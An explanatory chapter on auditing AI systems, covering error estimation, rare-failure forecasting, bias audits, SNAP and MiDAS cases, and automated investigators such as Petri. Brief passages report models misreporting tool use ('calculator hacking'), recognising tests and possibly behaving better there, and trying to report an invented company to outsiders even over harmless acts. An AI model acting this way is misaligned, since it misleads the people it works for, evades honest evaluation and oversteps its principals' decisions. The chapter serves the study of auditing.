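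Li and colleagues tested their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge described the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new type of failure. New types kept appearing for a long time because there were so many narrow ones. Broader categories would have allowed testing to stop sooner. Another version used cheaper, less reliable labels and checked only some of them against the ground truth. It needed an average of 896 checks, but the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions. The ground truth in these experiments came from AI judges, not from people.

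To estimate how many individual errors remain in one piece of work, an auditor can compare the errors that two reviewers find separately, just as a lawyer can repeat an AI's search to estimate how many precedents it missed. Ecologists count animals this way and call the method *capture and recapture*. If the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

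20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If there were 40 errors, independent reviewers who found 20 and 15 would share only 7 or 8 on average. Reviewers who tend to notice the same errors might share 10, and the estimate would then be 30, which implies 5 undiscovered errors when there are actually 15. Two AI reviewers that tend to miss the same errors would likewise make the work look cleaner than it is. If reviewers look for different things, their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high.

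### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary audit to find but still matter because AI systems give so many answers. If a system gives a million answers a day, a failure that occurs once in a million answers will happen about once a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls ordinary sampling computationally infeasible for failures with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

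Angell and colleagues get around this by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as only one thousandth of a failure. Auditors make the same correction when they check risky reports more often. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the estimates apply to one exact wording, and harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which most outside auditors lack.

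In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model instead. As the model writes, they shift sampling effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to forecast how likely the worst question among many thousands is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimate this chance for each question in the test set, look at how it rises from the worst 1 in 100 questions to the worst 1 in 1,000, and extend the trend to larger numbers of questions.

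The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 questions would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to predict the number of incidents. Each forecast also depends on only the ten riskiest questions in the test set, and assumes that later questions come from the same source.

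Developers can also check forecasts against what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use. Most forecasts for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

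The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

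For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming each would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, the ones a developer most needs to know about. But a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would still have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### A standing audit of food assistance

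The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food, has a permanent audit of this kind. It covers decisions by state agencies, most of them made by people. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information to work out the correct benefit. According to FOX 5 NY's *USDA: FY25 state payment error rates*, the states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, which provides a check on the state auditors.

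The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments and divides the sum by total benefits, so the two don't cancel out. For the 2025 fiscal year, USDA (2026) reported a national rate of 10.62%, slightly below the 10.93% that USDA (2025) reported for the year before.

From October 2027, a state whose estimated payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its SNAP benefit costs, which could mean hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 50,000 sampled cases come to only about 1,000 per state. If 6% of a state's cases were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 could easily show anything from 4.5% to 7.5%. The official rate measures dollars instead of cases, so its margin of error will differ, but chance could still decide whether a state near the threshold has to pay. APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026), a statement by an association of state agencies, also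 warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly.

The audit records what caused each error, so researchers can use it to compare ways of preventing errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated extra checks before payment in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. In one version, staff searched the cases that a statistical model ranked as riskiest. In another, an AI system flagged specific discrepancies for staff to check. In a combined version, staff checked the flags in order of risk, then searched the riskiest unflagged cases.

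Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the risk ranking alone could bring 25 below the threshold, AI flags alone could bring 19, and the combination could bring 26. Where both the risk ranking alone and the combination succeeded, the risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

Chohlas-Wood did not test an actual AI system, so the result depends on the accuracy he assumed. He assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. He also assumed that staff would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors, which is nearly eight corrections an hour per person. Without flags, he assumed that checking one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed half the time, so a staff member would average only three successes an hour even if every part contained an error. Much of the AI's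 advantage therefore comes from the assumptions. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when he varied the assumptions one at a time, but only a trial with real case files could show whether an AI system is accurate enough.

States that used AI flags would still need the random sample. The simulated AI can't detect income from a job that an applicant never mentioned, so a state that audited only flagged cases would miss those errors and underestimate its error rate. The random sample covers only households that receive benefits, so it can't show how many the agency wrongly turned away.

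### When the estimates stop being valid

A random sample describes only the system that produced it. If a developer replaces the model, 300 error-free outputs from the old version no longer limit the error rate of the new one. A sample can also go out of date while the same model stays in use. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. An auditor should therefore record which version produced each output and keep sampling after release.

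The people who use a system also change, and they bring new tasks. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Reweighting can correct for a change in users if the auditor knows how much more common each kind of task has become, but not for tasks that were absent from the sample.

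Test questions are also a poor substitute for real use if the model can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower error rate in the audit than in real use.

Failures that auditors can't recognise are the hardest to deal with. Suppose 2% of outputs contain errors that auditors can recognise, and another 3% contain errors that they can't. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around 2%, but the true rate is 5%. Correcting for sensitivity won't help if the calibration set relies on the same auditors' judgement, or on planted errors of the kinds they already know. The Good–Turing estimate counts only failures that someone has recognised, and two reviewers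 who miss the same kind of error will agree that it isn't there.

New evidence can sometimes reveal errors that more checking of the same kind can't. SNAP auditors interview households again partly because a file may not show unreported income. An auditor of AI-written reports could similarly contact the people a report describes, or wait to see whether its predictions come true.

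## Auditing AI decisions about people

Auditors often can't check an AI decision about a person by waiting to see whether the prediction behind it comes true, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid it. Waiting does work for a sales forecast, because the sales figures arrive whatever the forecast was.

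Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because outcomes (or "labels") exist only for people selected by an earlier decision. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail. Courts use algorithms to predict whether defendants will turn up for trial, but can check the predictions only for defendants whom a judge released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medicine has long had a similar problem, called verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they choose to test further, estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong.

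Suppose an AI system approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. The bank knows that 5% of the approved applicants defaulted, but to judge how well the system did overall, it would also need to know how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted.

| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | Refused, but would have repaid | Decisions that were right in hindsight |
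|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 61% |
| 60% | 160 | 81% |
| 90% | 40 | 93% |

The bank's records look the same in all three cases. The bank could learn more by approving a random 40 of the 400 anyway. If 16 of them defaulted, the default rate among all 400 would probably be between 25% and 57%. But the bank would have to bear the losses, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to test an algorithm.

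Where cases are assigned to officials more or less at random, an auditor can compare strict officials with lenient ones. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have held, and their outcomes are recorded. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the data never include outcomes for people whom every official would refuse. Guessing those outcomes from similar people who were accepted is risky. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may know things that are missing from the algorithm's data, so two defendants with identical records may differ in ways that explain why only one was released.

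### A health score that predicted cost

An auditor can also have data on many outcomes and check the wrong one. US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients given the same score by one such algorithm. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the scores understated Black patients' needs.

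Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

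A check of the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would have missed this. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both. The problem appeared when the researchers compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than equally ill White patients. The algorithm learned from spending that already reflected unequal access to care, even though race wasn't an input.

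To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, which gives a more realistic idea of what a correction could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions.

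The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This tested a possible correction, so it doesn't show how many patients later received different care.

Predicting cost looked reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The researchers found the failure because they had a separate measure of what the score was supposed to capture. An auditor of another system can do the same by writing down what the decision is for, finding a measure of that purpose that the system wasn't trained to predict, and comparing groups with equal scores on that measure.

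### Changing only the name

In *paired testing*, an auditor gives a system two cases that differ in a single attribute, such as the applicant's name. This avoids the selective labels problem because the auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserves an interview, only that the name shouldn't affect the decision.

Economists first used the method on human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied it to 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real US job advertisements. The two applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

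A pair shows a preference only when its two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so the gap in interview rates across all 24,024 pairs was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about evenly, and chance alone would almost never produce a split this uneven.

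Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from before 2024. The results are better evidence of differences between current models than of a change across the whole industry.

The design of a paired test can affect its result as much as the names do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any demographic effect on the rankings.

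The models also ranked applications as tied every time they were identical except for the name. When asked what such a request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other tests by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing the names across those qualifications, which cut the recognition rate to about 2%. In a further part of the study, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01 points. The study can't rule out small biases, and its rankings for lending and emergency care were too imprecise to rule out even a penalty as large as the biggest one found in an earlier study.

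A paired test finds only differences that somebody thought to test. It would have found nothing wrong with the hospital algorithm, because changing a patient's recorded race wouldn't have changed the score. A name is also a weak signal of a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed the applicants' demographic groups.

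Some unfair differences are unrelated to the groups that auditors usually compare. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. The researchers had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so current rates may differ. A test that changed only the names could not have found this preference, because both résumés in each pair would have the same style.

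### What auditors can see

Paired tests require only the ability to send a system questions, while the hospital audit needed records of real patients. Auditors with more access can more easily find out why a disparity arises.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What usually remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from outside | Compare answers to invented cases | How real cases turned out |
| An organisation's records | Compare real decisions and outcomes across groups | Outcomes for people it refused |
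| The model and its training data | Trace a disparity to its cause and test a correction | What people do with the system's advice |

Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. They found the cause using only the hospital's records and their knowledge of what the algorithm predicted. An organisation that buys an AI system may therefore be able to audit it without the developer's help, provided it keeps the system's scores and links them to outcomes.

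Developers can look for such problems before release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for auditors inside the company. In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and what harm it could do. They then map who builds it, who uses it and whom it affects, and begin a list of possible failures. Next they collect documents about the data and the model, then test the system against the risks they have identified. Finally, they discuss the results with the developers and decide what needs to change, or whether to release the system.

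Internal auditors can see what a company won't show outsiders, but their employer may want a favourable result. The procedure would have required someone to write down that the hospital score was meant to find patients in need but predicted cost. It is less certain that anyone would have objected, since the whole industry did the same.

### Appeals, and what happened in Michigan

People who receive a decision often know facts that the system lacks, so their appeals can reveal errors that no auditor thought to look for. But the number of appeals is a poor guide to how common errors are. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 500 people in each of two towns. In one town 100 of them appeal successfully, and in the other, where fewer people can get legal help, 10 do. Judging by successful appeals, errors would seem ten times as common in the first town, though the agency made the same number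 in both. People also rarely appeal against errors in their favour.

Michigan's unemployment agency showed how long errors can continue when nobody reviews decisions and appealing is difficult. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that searched for fraudulent claims. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for the first month and then lost their job appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could record fraud automatically if they didn't answer. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

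The automatic findings continued until August 2015. When the agency later reviewed its cases, it concluded that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Of the roughly 22,600 other findings, in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong. At the 85% error rate, a careful check of just 20 random automated findings in the first month would have exposed the problem by turning up about 17 wrong ones.

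### Duties to oversee and to audit

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

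These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Reviewing decisions one at a time may not correct a systematic error. At the hospital, doctors had the final say on many patients, and 19.2% of those who joined the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor who considers one patient at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across thousands of patients.

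Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year, and to publish a summary. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful disparity. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity that an audit finds.

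Few employers have published audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all such companies use software to manage applications. The rest haven't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover, and *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this situation.

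Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

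The published figures can also mislead, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If 15 of 25 men and 5 of 25 women in that group advanced, the true ratio would be 0.77. For tools that produce scores, auditors report how many people in each group scored above the median. This may hide a large disparity among the top scorers, which matters if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

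Critics of mandatory audits fear that employers will use a narrow calculation as proof of fairness, or choose whichever data give the best result. The hospital algorithm shows how an impact ratio can mislead. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's sample but 19.2% of those in the programme, so the ratio for White patients would have been about 0.57. An auditor who looked only at that number would have concluded that the programme was unfair to White patients, even though Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

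Defenders reply that these are reasons to write better laws. Gerchick and colleagues recommend changes including standard formats and a central public archive. They could find the weaknesses in New York's audits only because the law made employers publish the audits. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors treat the required ratios as a minimum and also examine how a company manages its system and assesses risks.

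Relying on lawsuits instead usually means waiting until people have been harmed. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Rejected applicants can rarely see how a tool treated everyone else, so a compulsory audit could give them evidence they would otherwise need a court to obtain. New York's experience is evidence against a law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them, with little checking of their answers, but it is much weaker evidence about how a mandate with outcome data and active enforcement would work.

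## Searching for failures that nobody has listed

An auditor who compares how often a hiring tool selects men and women won't discover that the tool also favors résumés written by the language model it runs on. Checklists and planned comparisons find only the failures that somebody already suspects. A random sample can include failures that nobody suspects, but it usually misses rare ones.

To illustrate the problem, *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that looks for web pages with hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Suppose that 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and that the classifier is right about 95% of pages of either kind. A random sample of 20,000 pages would include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier would miss only about one of them. The people checking the sample would also find about 1,000 harmless pages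 that the classifier had flagged.

Reviewers would find errors faster by checking the pages on which the classifier is least confident, but low confidence already gives some warning of those errors. They would still miss the "unknown unknowns", such as pages that the classifier confidently passes because they express a kind of hatred its developers never considered. Attenberg and colleagues give hatred of dwarves as a real example.

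### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to submit pages that a classifier would get wrong. They needed several attempts to get the payments right. At first, workers earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, but had to wait up to a few hours for other people to confirm each error. When the researchers let workers see the classifier's result immediately, most workers submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easiest to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for finding offensive pages that the classifier passed and harmless pages that it flagged, and paid more the more confident the classifier was in its wrong answer.

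For comparison, other people checked a random sample of pages from every level of classifier confidence. They found errors in 9% of pages for a hate speech classifier and 16% for an adult content classifier. Of the pages that paid workers submitted, 27% exposed errors in the hate speech classifier and just over 25% in the adult content classifier. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random sample were near misses.

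These percentages make the method look more efficient than it is. Workers could see the classifier's verdict and discard a page before submitting it, and the comparison doesn't count the time they spent searching. The more telling result is that the workers found different errors from those in the random sample. A new classifier trained on pages the workers found could accurately classify other pages they found, so their errors followed patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on that sample did poorly on the pages the workers found.

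Public contests have used the same idea. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 challenge that rewarded people for finding photographs that leading classifiers got wrong. A single failure may reveal little, though, since a photograph can be too blurred for anyone to classify. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) therefore proposes that contestants submit a rule that picks out a whole group of cases, together with a model that does better on that group, which shows that the cases aren't simply impossible to get right.

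### Dividing a search between promising and unexplored groups

Paid workers have to decide where to look. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that decides this for them, so people only have to supply the correct answer for each case it selects. The paper gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the dogs from the cats in these pictures, so the classifier confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

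The algorithm first groups the cases that the classifier confidently gave a particular label, such as "cat". It favours groups that have a short description and whose members have similar features and confidence scores. White dogs might end up in one group and white cats in another. A person then checks one case from each group. After that, the algorithm uses a *bandit* rule to choose the next group.

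The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler who faces several machines has to choose between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In a basic version of the rule, each group's score is

average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of checks so far and *n* is the number in that group. A check earns 1 if it finds a confident error and 0 if it doesn't, minus a small charge for the effort of checking. The second term is large for groups that people have hardly checked, so a few disappointing results don't rule a group out.

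Suppose 10 checks in group A have found 4 errors and 2 checks in group B have found none. Without the deduction for effort, the scores change as follows if further checks in B also find no errors.

| Checks in B, all without errors | Score of A | Score of B | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.58 | B |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.31 | B |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.15 | B |
| 5 | 1.14 | 1.04 | A |

The search tries group B three more times before returning to A. Lakkaraju and colleagues also adjusted the rule because groups run out of cases. As people check more of a group, its older results count for less, because they are a weaker guide to the cases that remain.

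In a test with real pictures of cats and dogs, the algorithm kept choosing from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It chose white cats less often, because the training data had included them and the classifier seldom got them wrong. The researchers compared their bandit rule with several others on this dataset and three text datasets. Their rule came closest to the best possible choices on three of the four and was narrowly beaten on the fourth.

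However, the researchers had themselves created the blind spots in three of the datasets by removing particular kinds of example from the training data, which made errors likely to cluster, as the method requires. If errors share no feature recorded in the data, the algorithm does no better than a random search. It also can't find failures on white dogs if the cases include no white dogs. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* again relies on human imagination, by turning the model's confident predictions into readable rules and challenging workers to think of exceptions. A worker who reads "white animals are cats" may well think of a white dog.

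Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many errors in these experiments are not surprising. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted any error made with more than 65% confidence, but a classifier that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time. A search has found a weakness only if errors are more common than the confidence scores imply. A simple measure of this is

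errors found / errors expected from the confidence scores.

If people check 100 predictions made with 70% confidence, they should expect about 30 errors. If they find 30, the ratio is 1 and they learn nothing new, while 45 errors give a ratio of 1.5. Maurer and Bennette also re-examined a later search method designed to cover many kinds of case. By its own measure of success, it did worse than simply checking the least confident predictions.

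Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, looked for a better sign of error than low confidence. They measured how much they had to alter an image before a classifier changed its answer, then selected images that needed less alteration than others with the same confidence. The classifiers got more of these images wrong than their confidence scores implied, even though the researchers had first adjusted the scores to match the classifiers' accuracy on other data.

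### Finding what a group of errors has in common

A company that has the correct answers for a large test set can see which cases a model gets wrong, but it may not know what those cases have in common. *Slice discovery* looks for groups of similar cases, called slices, on which a model does badly.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the fact that a neural network represents each input as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and that similar inputs tend to lie close together. Their method moves a "spotlight" through this space to find the region with the highest average error. The spotlight has a minimum size, such as 2% of the data, because otherwise it would shrink until it contained only the single worst error.

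The method revealed that a program for judging product reviews, trained only on English sentences, rated Spanish reviews as negative. Reading the reviews with the largest errors would not have revealed this, since most of them were mislabelled. One called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars.

With the spotlight, people still have to work out what the examples in a slice have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also automates this step. It uses a model to place images and text in the same space, finds clusters of errors there, and describes each cluster with the nearest phrase. Such a method might find a weakness in some models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. These models have learned to look for the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

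Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, a method that searches for groups of examples a model gets wrong, on 1,235 problems where they already knew of one such group. Domino found the group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the group's exact name in 35%. It missed the group in most problems, even though people could describe every group in words.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices help people predict new failures. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a model had mostly failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some sets came from Domino, some came from another method called PlaneSpot, and some were errors chosen at random. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model failed on. The researchers then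 found other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the photographs | Average number that fitted the student's description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

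The students' descriptions fitted significantly more photographs with either method than with random errors, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. The researchers could test only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs for the rest.

A description that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs was correct 60% of the time, no better than the 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two methods. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in all weathers, and 200 of the test photographs show signs in snow. It will miss about 20 of those, and a slice discovery method may group these 20 together because they look alike. Anyone who sees them will conclude that the model fails in snow, though it gets 90% of snowy signs right, the same as in other weather. A team should therefore test a description on new cases before it spends money on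 a remedy. Asking several people to describe each slice may also help, since all three students who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time.

### AI investigators

Slice discovery works best for models that choose from a fixed set of labels. A chatbot or agent can fail in far more ways, and some failures appear only after a long exchange, so a test set may not contain the situations that cause them. Developers now use AI systems to invent such situations.

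In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) showed people and GPT-3.5 examples of confident errors by smaller language models, then asked them to explain the errors, guess what other failures were possible, and write new training examples. Training on the examples written by people reduced confident errors by 16%, and training on those written by GPT-3.5 reduced them by 22%. These models are now old, but GPT-3.5 could already generalise from known errors about as usefully as the people in the study, and at far lower cost.

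Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI models in three roles. An *auditor* model receives a short instruction, invents a scenario and plays every other part in it, including the user and any tools. A *target* model, the one being tested, responds. A *judge* model then reads the conversation and scores it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an example of an instruction and a scoring guide. In this example, the auditor has to make one clearly harmful request and invent a disguise for it, such as a role-play or a false claim of authority. The judge scores a clear refusal 1, meaningful partial help 5 to 7, and concrete help 8 to 10.

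The first tests with Petri covered 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. In some scenarios, models that discovered wrongdoing at an invented company tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers then varied the scenario and found a failure that few people would have thought to check for. Models sometimes tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea.

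Anthropic's Bloom takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often and how severely it occurs. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, searches existing traces of agents' work for a behaviour that the user describes in ordinary words, then groups the results. It suits an organisation with thousands of traces and only a vague idea of what went wrong.

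AI investigators also have blind spots. Their instructions still come from somebody's list of concerns, and a judge that scores only deception may ignore a strange failure of another kind. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor model brings out can depend on the background material it receives. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the same Claude model was both auditor and judge, so it could fail to think of a scenario and also fail to recognise the problem if one came up. Because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, the share of conversations that go wrong is not an estimate of how often such behaviour happens in normal use.

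Target models may also behave differently if they recognise an invented scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added ways to make scenarios more realistic, as well as 70 new scenarios. The next version added a component called Dish, which can run tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in a real product. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

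### Comparing an old model with a new one

When a developer replaces a model, giving the same inputs to both versions narrows the search for new failures. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 questions, each with one correct answer, through both models:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 950 | 10 |
| **Old model wrong** | 25 | 15 |

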